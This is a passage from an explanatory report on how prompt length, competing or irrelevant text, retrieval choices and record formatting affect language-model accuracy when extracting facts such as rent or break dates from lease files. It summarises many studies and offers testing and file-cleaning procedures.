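| With solutions (about 251,000 and 733,000 tokens) | GPT-5.4 | 43.4 | 41.2 | −2.2 |
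| With solutions (about 251,000 and 733,000 tokens) | Claude Opus 5 | 87.6 | 86.0 | −1.6 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but there may still be a real effect. For GPT-5.5 with padding that had no solutions, the variation between runs is compatible with anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about one, and all five changes are losses. Even so, accuracy clearly does not collapse, since nearly all of it remains when the prompt grows eightfold.

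The shorter prompt was about 99,000 tokens long, so the comparison does not measure any loss below that length. Elsewhere in the study, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6 percent of puzzles of this kind with no memory in the prompt, about ten percentage points more than with 99,000 tokens of padding. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the two tests used the same puzzles and settings. If so, the first 99,000 tokens reduced accuracy more than the next 690,000 did.

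The task also matters. ATLAS tested GPT-5.5 too, and the model's average score for retrieval, aggregation and reasoning fell from 89 to 79 when the range of prompt lengths was extended to a million tokens. The ATLAS average includes much shorter prompts, which could explain part of the difference. But each puzzle in the padding test comes with its own examples, so the model can ignore the rest of the prompt, whereas someone who asks for a break date usually needs the model to search the whole text. The padding test therefore shows that a current model can solve puzzles despite a lot of unneeded text, but it doesn't measure how often the model would find a single clause in that text or invent one that is missing.

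Newer models have improved quickly at finding items in long texts. A common test, MRCR, puts several nearly identical requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to one of them, such as the third. *Long Context Benchmarks* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 76 percent on the eight-request version at a million tokens, as of March 2026. For inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, OpenAI reports 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. For inputs between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, it reports 91.5 and 100 percent, respectively.

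The developer reported these figures, and each is the best result at any level of reasoning effort, so a model may do worse on an ordinary request. Even so, older results are a poor guide to how well the latest models find text. The older results may be a better guide to fabrication, because every MRCR question has an answer in the conversation. Even a perfect score does not show what a model would do if the user asked for a ninth letter that does not exist.

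### Retrieved passages or whole documents

Supplying only the best passages from a search can help if the model reads short prompts more reliably, but the model cannot use a passage that the search missed. Suppose the search finds the right passage with probability *r*, the model answers correctly from that passage with probability *s*, and it answers correctly from the whole text with probability *w*. Searching first gives more correct answers than supplying the whole text when *r* × *s* is greater than *w*.

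If Qwen3 Coder 480B's 93 percent at 32,000 tokens stands in for *s* and its 82 percent at 200,000 for *w*, the search must succeed more than 88 percent of the time to be worthwhile. For a model that is right 99 percent of the time with a passage and 96 percent with the whole text, the search must succeed 97 percent of the time. As models get better at reading long texts, a mediocre search becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone. (The calculation ignores lucky guesses and says nothing about fabrication.)

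The customs study by Sobhani and colleagues compared the two directly. Full documents helped greatly when a question depended on a series of rule changes, but hurt slightly when one clause was enough. A lease calls for both approaches, because the rent may be in one clause while the conditions for a break date could be spread over a definition, a notice clause and a side letter.

Confirming that a fact is absent takes more text than finding one that is present. A model can find the rent in a single clause of a lease, but it has to read the whole lease, and any amendments, to establish that there is no break clause. If it receives only ten passages, it can correctly report only that those passages contain no break clause. A search system should therefore record "not found in the passages supplied" separately from "not in the lease", and check the full document before it concludes that the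 clause is absent.

There is less evidence on how many passages to retrieve. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) describes a test that changed the number of passages but kept the search method, model and prompt the same. A score for whether the supplied text supported the answers stayed fairly steady at low numbers of passages, but fell when the system supplied more than ten. A score for the answers' relevance barely changed, because it measures similarity to the question, and an unsupported answer can be as similar as a correct one.

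The model was a small one running on local hardware, so ten passages is not a general limit. Passages also become less relevant further down the search results, so adding more made the prompt both longer and less relevant. The result is mainly useful as a reason to test several numbers of passages rather than accept a retrieval program's default.

Adding useful text does not help every model. In *RAL2M* (2026), a study of language models that judge matches in a service system, adding retrieved passages raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.6 points for four of five models. For the fifth, a Qwen model that had been the most accurate, accuracy fell from 63.9 to 61.1 percent. *RAL2M* suggests that extra length or peripheral information can distract a model, but these changes are small and the comparison does not identify their cause.

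Retrieval adds another source of variation. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that rewording a question can change which documents a search returns, and that this was more likely for questions with inconsistent answers. If one user asks about a lease's "break clause" and another asks about its "early exit", the search could return different clauses. Supplying the whole lease removes this risk, although the wording can still affect how the model reads it.

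Longer prompts also cost more. At OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens, a prompt of 113,000 tokens costs about $1.13 and one of 300 tokens costs 0.3 cents, excluding the answer. The difference hardly matters for one lease, but the input for a thousand questions would cost about $1,130 instead of $3, unless the system can reuse stored input at a lower rate.

### Choosing an amount

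None of these studies gives a token count that suits every task. To look for a suitable amount, a user can start with the shortest sufficient text and add to it, keeping the model, question, instructions and settings the same.

1. Collect leases whose contents are already known, including some that lack the fact in question.
2. For each field, identify the smallest sufficient text. For the rent, this may be the payment clause and the definition of "rent". For a missing break clause, it is the whole lease with its amendments.
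3. Ask the question with only that text. If the model fails here, a longer prompt is unlikely to help, and the instructions or the model need attention first.
4. Add text in stages that match real choices, such as the rest of the lease, then the letters, then the complete file. With a search system, try three, five, ten and twenty passages.
5. At each stage, count omissions, fabrications and grounding errors separately. Count mistaken abstentions with the omissions.
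6. Choose the smallest amount beyond which omissions stop falling. Choose less if fabrications or grounding errors start to rise first and would do more harm.

Suppose a user asks a model for the break date in each of 100 leases, of which 60 have a break clause and 40 do not. The figures below are invented. To keep the example simple, the model never gives a wrong date for a lease that has a break clause.

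| Text supplied | Break dates missed, out of 60 | Break dates invented, out of 40 | Correct answers, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three retrieved passages | 12 | 2 | 86 |
| Whole lease | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| Complete file | 3 | 9 | 88 |

The three passages and the complete file have nearly the same total accuracy, but the passages mostly cause omissions, which a better search could reduce, while the complete file causes fabrications, which a tenant might act on. The whole lease is the best choice here. With so few leases, the difference between two and three invented dates is not meaningful, and even the difference between three and nine could be partly chance, so the test is worth repeating on more leases if the decision matters.

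When a longer prompt gives a wrong answer, the user needs to know whether the search failed or the model misread the text. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends supplying a verified passage directly. If the model then answers correctly, either the search missed the passage or the model failed to use it among the others. Checking the search results will show which. If the answer is still wrong, a better search will not correct it.

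The survey also suggests replacing the passage with a plausible false one to see whether the model answers from the text or from its learned knowledge. For example, the user could change the rent in a copy of the lease from £1,450 to £1,390 and ask again. If the model still answers £1,450, it is not taking the rent from the edited clause, and may have found the old figure elsewhere in the file.

The amount of text needs testing again whenever the model changes, even within one family. In Roig's tests with 128,000 tokens of context, the lowest fabrication rate for GLM 4.6 was 13.75 percent, compared with 3.19 percent for its predecessor, GLM 4.5.

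## Removing text that competes with the answer

Cutting old drafts and other flats' leases from the landlord's file shortens the prompt and also removes passages that a model could mistake for the answer. If the prompt's length causes most of the errors, cutting any irrelevant text helps, but if the competing passages cause most of them, a user can leave harmless text in and concentrate on finding the old drafts and other leases.

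In an early study of this question, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems, such as a remark about the age of Claire's father in a problem about the ages of Claire and Jessica. Varying the sentence produced 58,052 versions, and the researchers tested two early OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5, on a sample of 4,000. No prompting method solved all the sampled versions of more than 18 percent of the problems it had solved in their original form. This standard is strict, because the sample held about 40 versions of each problem. Still, one sentence hardly changes the length of a prompt, so its content must have caused most of the errors. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped.

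### How passages share a model's attention

When a model generates a token, its attention mechanism gives each earlier token a score for how well it matches what the model is looking up. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the model takes in information from each token in proportion to its share. If the evidence has score *s*₁ and the other tokens have scores *s*₂ to *s*ₙ, the share of the evidence is

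exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)).

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 10, among 1,000 neutral tokens that score 0. Since exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1, the evidence's share is 22,026 / 23,026, or 0.957. The table shows how this share changes when the other text changes.

| Other text in the prompt | Share of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 neutral tokens at score 0 | 0.957 |
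| The same, plus one rival at score 10 | 0.489 |
| The same, plus three rivals at score 10 | 0.247 |
| 32,000 neutral tokens at score 0, no rival | 0.408 |
| 32,000 neutral tokens at score −3, no rival | 0.933 |

One rival takes as much attention as 22,026 neutral tokens that each score 0, or about 442,000 that each score −3. The formula alone therefore can't show whether length or competition does more harm. Long neutral text can be nearly harmless or worse than a rival, depending on scores that have to be measured in a real model. A real model also has many attention heads, each with its own scores, so no single head's share of attention determines the answer.

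### Contradictions and shared formats

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared the effects of neutral filler and competing text in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the prompt's length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing text was sentences in the same format, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns.

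Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96 to 100 percent of the time with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but only 11 to 21 percent of the time with competing sentences in the same positions. At 32,000 tokens, the competing text typically cut the probability of the correct code to less than 1 percent of its value in a short prompt, while filler made of numbers left it almost unchanged. Three of the other four models also stayed accurate with neutral filler, although Liu tested them only up to 4,000 tokens. The accuracy of the fourth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91 percent at about 2,000 tokens.

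There were only 51 nouns, so a long prompt was bound to mention the river again. At 32,000 tokens, about 50 sentences gave the river a different code. These sentences conflict with the correct answer, whereas a sentence about the lamp's code shares only the format. Liu could separate the two effects in prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens, because some of those prompts contained no conflict. Accuracy was 97 to 100 percent without a conflicting statement and 25 to 52 percent with at least one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single conflict cut the probability of the correct code to about a quarter, and five cut it to about 4 percent. The number of extra sentences that shared only the format explained at most 0.3 percent of the variation in the results.

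If a prompt gives the river two codes and nothing shows which is current, even a careful human reader could only guess. The fall to between 11 and 21 percent therefore shows the effect of contradictory text, not a failure by the model to find the evidence. Every prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict, so the experiment does not measure the effect of format alone in longer text.

The same is true of an experiment by Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026). They gave Gemma 3 4B a sentence containing a secret code among 50 other sentences, and replaced some of those 50 with copies of the code sentence that differed only in the number. Each accuracy figure comes from 15 trials. The last column shows the calculated accuracy of picking one of the stated codes at random.

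| Near-copies among the 50 | Accuracy | Random choice among the codes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Ghaffari and colleagues correctly emphasise that the first one or two near-copies cause most of the drop in performance. But guessing produces the same curve, so the result can be explained without assuming a special weakness in the model.

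In the same experiment, accuracy stayed at 100 percent when the prompt included 20, 50 or 100 other sentences that gave numbers in the same format but under a different label, such as "backup code". On this simple task, a label was enough for even a small model to pick the right number.

Shared format can still cause some errors in longer text. In another test, Ghaffari and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, two models from 2025, 300 records totaling about 20,000 tokens and asked for one fact about a fictional character, such as the name of the character's castle. Both models were always right when the other 299 records were about unrelated objects or other facts from the same fictional world. When every record used the same template for a different character, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9 percent and GPT-4.1's to 96.7 percent. Claude's fall amounts to four errors in 36 answers,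 and GPT-4.1's could be due to chance. Some errors are likely in similar files, such as 300 leases on one landlord's standard form, even if no two documents disagree.

In these tests, competing text mostly led to grounding errors. When GPT-4o had to find a fact among decoys in a novel, every wrong answer was a decoy value from the passage. The evidence that such text also causes fabrication is weak. *Shadows in the Attention* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hallucination rates in small models rose to 100 percent as misleading snippets accumulated, but in four of the models the rate was already 90 to 94 percent in the first round. From the seventh round on, three models also had identical scores, to four decimal places, for similarity to the correct answer, which suggests that something was wrong with the scoring.

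### What attention scores predict

Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the evidence, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short prompt. Over 126,473 trials with prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, this share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the results, depending on the model, while length explained 2 to 8 percent. The narrow range of lengths limited how much variation length could explain, but attention was also the far better predictor in two models tested from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

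In prompts without a conflict, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation, so the measure seems to reflect mainly whether the text contradicts itself. Liu also did not change the attention to test whether the answer would change, so something else about the conflicting prompts could have caused both the lower attention and the errors. The results come from one synthetic task and very small models.

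### Related passages of ordinary text

Many distractors in real files share the answer's subject without contradicting it, like those in Chroma's tests. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the proportion of such passages in 128,000-token prompts. Each prompt contained one passage that answered a factual question. The rest was a mixture of related Wikipedia passages without the answer and weaker distractors, either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences about grass and sky.

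The first related passages did disproportionate harm. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, 58 percent of the total accuracy loss had occurred once related passages made up a tenth of the filler. Attention scores in Llama 3.1 8B may explain this. The evidence scored 7 to 10 above the repeated sentences about grass and sky, but only 2 to 3 above the related passages. The average gap between the two kinds of filler was 5.83, and exp(5.83) is about 340, so a token in a related passage gets about as much attention as 340 tokens in the repeated sentences. When related passages make up a tenth of the filler, they receive about 97 percent of the attention that goes to filler.

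A second experiment by Gao and colleagues found that removing random passages can help almost as much as removing related ones. They prepared two kinds of prompt of about 131,000 tokens. One was 80 percent related and 20 percent random passages, and they gradually removed the related ones. In the other, the proportions were reversed and they removed the random ones. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both as the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens. Removing the related passages gave clearly better results only at 27,000 tokens, when the first prompt contained almost only random passages and the second almost only related ones.

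In the second kind of prompt, accuracy improved as random passages were removed, even though the amount of related text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. Removing random passages should hardly have helped if competition from related ones were the whole explanation. Random Wikipedia text may compete more strongly than the filler in Liu's test, or length itself may reduce accuracy. Either way, removing half of the related passages helps no more than removing the same amount of random text, and the extra benefit comes from removing nearly all the related passages.

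Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept the length and number of excerpts fixed. They gave two small models 20 excerpts of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. With that excerpt alone, Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5 percent of the time. Adding the 19 excerpts that best matched the question lowered this to 24.5 percent. Replacing 15 of those 19 with weaker matches raised it to 30.5 percent, recovering 6 of the 28 points lost. Qwen2.5-1.5B recovered 4.5 of 29.5 points, which could be chance, but it clearly improved on a looser measure that accepts any reply containing the answer. The remaining loss could come from the four strong competitors still in the prompt, the number of excerpts or the length.

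In a similar test with images, content accounted for more of the loss. Models in *Back to the Question* (2026) answered a question about one image while distracting images were also in the prompt. Replacing the distractors with black images of the same size removed their content but kept the input the same length. On average, the distractors' content accounted for 69 to 81 percent of the lost accuracy, depending on the model, and length accounted for the rest.

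### The case that length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that length itself harms performance, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. They also tested separately whether the model could copy out the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, so it could evidently find the text, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 percent lower than without filler.

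Du and colleagues then tried to remove all distraction by masking the filler (hiding it from the attention mechanism). The model could attend only to the facts and the question, as in the short prompt, but the software still numbered the positions as if the filler were there. The table gives accuracy in percent without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
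| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| School arithmetic | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Hidden text cannot compete for attention, so these losses look like a pure effect of length. Liu objects that masking leaves a gap of thousands of positions in the visible text, which doesn't occur in ordinary long prompts or in training. To test this objection, Liu masked the neutral filler in the secret-code task. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99 percent of the time when the filler was visible and 48 to 54 percent when it was masked. Because masking the filler lowered accuracy at the same length, masking does not isolate the effect of length.

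Du and colleagues also tried blank space as filler and found smaller losses, but blank space can itself affect accuracy. On exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of padding, it scored 57.5 percent if the padding was visible neutral text, 53.9 percent if it was masked and 36.0 percent if it was blank space. Blank space did less harm to the larger commercial models in Du and colleagues' study. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic and 1 point on exam questions, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the arithmetic.

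Liu's objection is convincing for finding a fact but less so for reasoning, because Liu did not test exam questions with more than about 4,000 tokens of visible filler.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) provide better evidence on reasoning in *Reasoning Shift*, which used no masking. They put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad mathematics problems and gave them to models that reason in writing before they answer.

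| Model | Correct, problem alone (%) | Correct, after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

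In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, the models briefly labelled the Shakespeare extract irrelevant and moved on. The biggest change was that they did less checking after reaching a first answer. The researchers removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and let the model continue. It stopped within 64 tokens 21 percent of the time when the prompt held only the problem, and 46 percent of the time with 16,000 tokens of extra text. In a smaller test of two models, most of the lost accuracy was on medium and hard problems. Extra text should therefore reduce accuracy less when a model copies a rent from a lease than when it works out a break date from several clauses.

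Other results on reasoning are mixed. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) reports that accuracy on the simplest logic questions fell from 99 to 86 percent when the typical context grew from 133 to 2,604 tokens. Several questions shared the longer context, so the added text probably included competing facts. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested newer models on questions about networks. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38 and 44 percent at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71 to 60 percent, which could be chance. The type of filler (essays, code or Wikipedia text) made no clear difference, but none of it contradicts the answer.

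### Irrelevant text and a running count

Neutral text can seriously reduce accuracy when a model has to carry a value from one step to the next. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on a ledger of 400 records, sent one per message. For each record, the model wrote how many it had processed so far and added two numbers. It also had to recognise records it had seen before. The count was never wrong in 20 runs without extra text, but it went wrong in all 20 runs where a block of irrelevant text preceded each record. A repeat on a second machine gave the same result. Addition errors did not clearly increase.

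Irrelevance may not have been the problem. A block listing the codes of earlier records, which was relevant to spotting repeats, also broke the count in every run. In a later 200-step test, blocks of real codes and blocks of invented codes each broke it in 19 of 20 runs.

The model appears to take the count from its own previous line. When Serval changed one of those lines so that the count was 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the exact count before each message prevented the errors. With irrelevant blocks present, the count was wrong in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder, in 19 with neutral text of the same length as the reminder, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable.

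The experiment used one small model and a very simple count, and Serval's software supplied the correct number. If a model has to keep a total while working through a hundred leases, the sensible precaution is to let ordinary software do the counting and put the current total in each new prompt.

### Cleaning the file without losing the answer

Cutting text can also remove the evidence. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) shortened prompts in which facts were scattered through the text of novels. Removing the middle three-quarters of each prompt lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 92 to 31 percent, because fewer than 1 percent of the shortened prompts still contained the facts. When the cuts left every fact in place, its accuracy was 93 percent before and 95 percent after. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 33 to 43 percent when the cuts kept every fact, and fell to 16 percent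 when they removed the middle.

Arjmandi could cut carefully because the test's structure showed which sentences mattered. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on another test after cuts that supposedly removed only irrelevant conversation. A user cutting text from a lease file has to judge relevance without that help, and a definition on page 2 may look irrelevant to a break clause on page 14.

Automatic filtering involves the same trade-off. Ghaffari and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer 100 questions that each required two passages, from prompts of up to 512,000 tokens. At that maximum length, a keyword search that kept only 16 passages retained both necessary ones for 79 questions. Compared with using the full text, the model answered about nine more of those 79 correctly but about seven fewer of the other 21, a net gain of only two. Keeping 192 passages still shortened the prompt to about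 25,000 tokens and retained both necessary passages for 93 questions. The model then answered 64 questions correctly, up from 57 with the full text, though this gain is of borderline significance.

Another way to shorten a prompt is to have the model copy out the relevant passages and answer from those alone in a new conversation. Du and colleagues tested this on school arithmetic problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of filler, and Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about documents. The method works only if the model copies everything that matters. Exact quotations are safer than a summary because the user can check them against the source.

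None of these studies tests a complete cleaning procedure, but together they support one for a lease file.

1. Keep the original file untouched and clean a copy.
2. Remove duplicates. By the formula above, three copies of an old draft could leave the signed lease with a quarter of the attention. Compare near-duplicates before deleting either, because an amendment may differ from the lease by a single figure.
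3. Put the date and status at the top of each remaining document, such as "Signed lease, in force from 1 March 2026" or "Unsigned draft, January 2026".
4. Resolve conflicts where possible. If the signed lease gives the rent as £1,450 and the draft gives £1,400, remove the draft. Don't go by which figure appears most often, since a wrong figure may simply have been copied more.
5. Label any conflict that remains. If a later letter gives a third figure and nobody knows whether the landlord agreed to it, keep both documents and tell the model: "If the documents give different rents, report each one with its source and date. Do not choose between them."
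6. Remove text on the same subject that cannot affect the answer, such as the lease for the flat next door. Try to remove all of it, because the first few related passages do the most harm. Unrelated text matters less for finding a fact, but is worth cutting if the question requires several steps of reasoning.
7. Check that no evidence has gone. Search the cleaned copy for each clause, definition and amendment that the answer depends on, then ask the same questions of both versions. If the answers differ, go back to the original document to find out which is right.

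## Laying out the text and the instructions

After cleaning the lease file, the user still has to decide how to format each record, how to order the documents, and where to put the question and the instructions. These choices don't change the facts in the prompt.

### One record in four formats

Here are some facts from the example lease, now labelled Flat 3, in prose:

```
The lease for Flat 3 starts on 1 March 2026 and runs for three
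years. The rent is £1,450 a month and the deposit is £2,000.
```

In plain lines:

```
Flat 3
Start date: 1 March 2026
Term: three years
Rent: £1,450 a month
Deposit: £2,000
```

In Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type:

```
### Flat 3
- **Start date:** 1 March 2026
- **Term:** three years
- **Rent:** £1,450 a month
- **Deposit:** £2,000
```

And as a table:

```
Flat 3
| Attribute  | Value          |
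| Start date | 1 March 2026   |
| Term       | three years    |
| Rent       | £1,450 a month |
| Deposit    | £2,000         |
```

For a human reader, plain lines make a single value easy to find because its label is next to it. The Markdown heading also shows where each record begins, which helps in a file of several hundred. A table is best for comparing values, especially with one row per flat. Prose is slowest to scan but best for expressing a condition, such as a rent that rises if the tenant keeps a dog. A model receives all four formats as a sequence of tokens, in which bold type is only extra asterisks, so it may not benefit from them in the same ways.

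### The Book of Veyra

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested these four formats on an invented world called the Book of Veyra. A program generated 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures without using a language model, and gave each a unique name and attributes such as a founding year. No model could have learned these facts in training. Many entities share attribute values, so the text contains many near-matches, but Eliav scored only facts that a model was very unlikely to guess.

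Eliav cut the corpus to six nominal lengths, from 2,000 tokens (34 entities) to 512,000 (8,779 entities). Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at all six lengths, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models at the four lengths up to 128,000 tokens. At each length, Eliav asked 20 questions about stated facts, three times in each format.

Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98 percent of these questions correctly in every format. Differences appeared starting at 128,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the cases where Eliav found real differences.

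| Model and nominal length | Prose | Plain lines | Markdown | Table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 | 86.7 | 38.3 | 81.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 256,000 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, 512,000 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 95.0 |

Plain lines were 48 points behind the best formats for Claude Haiku but gave the best result for Claude Sonnet at 512,000 tokens. The results matched neither of the possible outcomes Eliav had set out before the experiment, which were that all the other formats would beat prose or that tables would beat everything else.

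Length does not explain the Haiku result, because the plain version was the shortest, at about 94,000 tokens against 114,000 to 128,000 for the others. The result may have occurred because plain lines don't mark where each record begins, but this did no visible harm to Sonnet at 512,000 tokens. Sonnet's pattern comes partly from abstention, since three in four of its wrong answers with Markdown at that length were statements that there was insufficient information.

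Each percentage is based on only 20 different questions, so a 5-point gap means little. Eliav says that Gemini's best format really did change between the two lengths, but also reports that Gemini's apparent gain with Markdown disappeared when the same 20 questions were asked at every length. The safer conclusion is that format made no clear difference to Gemini.

Markup also uses tokens. Compared with plain lines, prose took 22 percent more tokens, Markdown 26 percent and tables 37 percent. At the longest setting, the tables took about 512,000 tokens and the plain lines 374,000. The tables took more partly because each entity had its own table, which repeated the same labels. One large table with a row per flat would give each label once and should use far fewer tokens, but Eliav did not test that layout.

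### No invented facts, but more refusals

Eliav also asked about facts that the text never stated, and the models invented none in 5,760 answers. But in Roig's tests, even the best open-weight models fabricated some answers. Eliav's models are mostly newer, though the test may also be easier. The answers come from about 120 different questions, all about one kind of synthetic record, and a model that declined to answer every question would also score perfectly.

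Some models did abstain far too often. In a third set of questions, Eliav asked the models to confirm a false value, for example that a star was 500 thousand kilometres wide when the text gave 412 thousand. The models seldom agreed with the false value (at most 8.3 percent of the time in any condition), but they declined to answer more often as the text grew. The table gives the percentage of refusals.

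| Model | 2,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 89.6 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4 | 31.7 | 21.7 | 57.9 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8 | 12.5 | 36.2 | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8 | 8.8 | 15.4 | – | – |

These abstentions are mistakes, since the text contained the true value, and they affect how to interpret the zero fabrications. Gemini almost never refused at 64,000 tokens, so its lack of fabrications there suggests that it could distinguish missing facts from present ones. Haiku may have fabricated nothing at 128,000 tokens because it refused nearly every question of that kind.

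Haiku could still find facts at that length. Averaged over the four formats, it answered 73 percent of direct questions correctly and declined 90 percent of requests to confirm a false figure. So asking "What is the rent?" may be safer than asking "The rent is £1,400, isn't it?", but this is only a hint because Eliav did not design the two sets of questions as matched pairs.

### How older results on formatting have held up

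Studies of older models found large effects from much smaller changes. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only details such as separators, capitalization and spacing in prompts for 53 tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. The formats that worked well often differed between models.

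*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML (the last two are notations that programs use for labelled data). On the task closest to extraction, finding names in financial text, GPT-3.5 scored 37 with plain text and 25 with YAML. Two versions of GPT-4 did better with YAML, scoring about 53, compared with 47 to 49 with plain text. GPT-4's scores generally varied less between formats, but one version scored 76 percent on a programming test with plain text and 22 percent with JSON.

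Some of this variation probably came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 differently worded and formatted prompts. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the prompts when scored by a standard method that compares the probabilities of the answer options. When another model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 28 points to 0.5. Sclar and colleagues reported most of their results with probability-based scoring, so their largest gaps may overstate how much the answers themselves changed.

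People who checked a sample of the answers for Hua and colleagues largely agreed with the judge. By their labels, 27 percent of the questions were answered correctly with some of the 12 prompts and incorrectly with others. A model's average score can therefore stay steady while individual answers change, which matters to someone who needs a single answer, such as the rent in one lease.

Studies still disagree about how much formatting matters. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples can move accuracy by 30 points. By contrast, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, ran GPT-4o 8,200 times on programming problems and found only minor gains in correctness from rewriting the problems as JSON, Markdown or YAML. Eliav's results are the most relevant to finding facts in a document, and they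 show almost no effect from format up to 64,000 tokens. A user with one lease can therefore keep whatever clean format it comes in, but testing two formats is worthwhile for a file of several hundred thousand tokens.

### Where the answer stands in the text

The order of the documents strongly affected the accuracy of earlier models. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, one of which contained the answer, and varied the position of that passage. Accuracy was highest when the passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percent. With 20 or 30 passages, its lowest accuracy was below the 56.1 percent it achieved with no passages.

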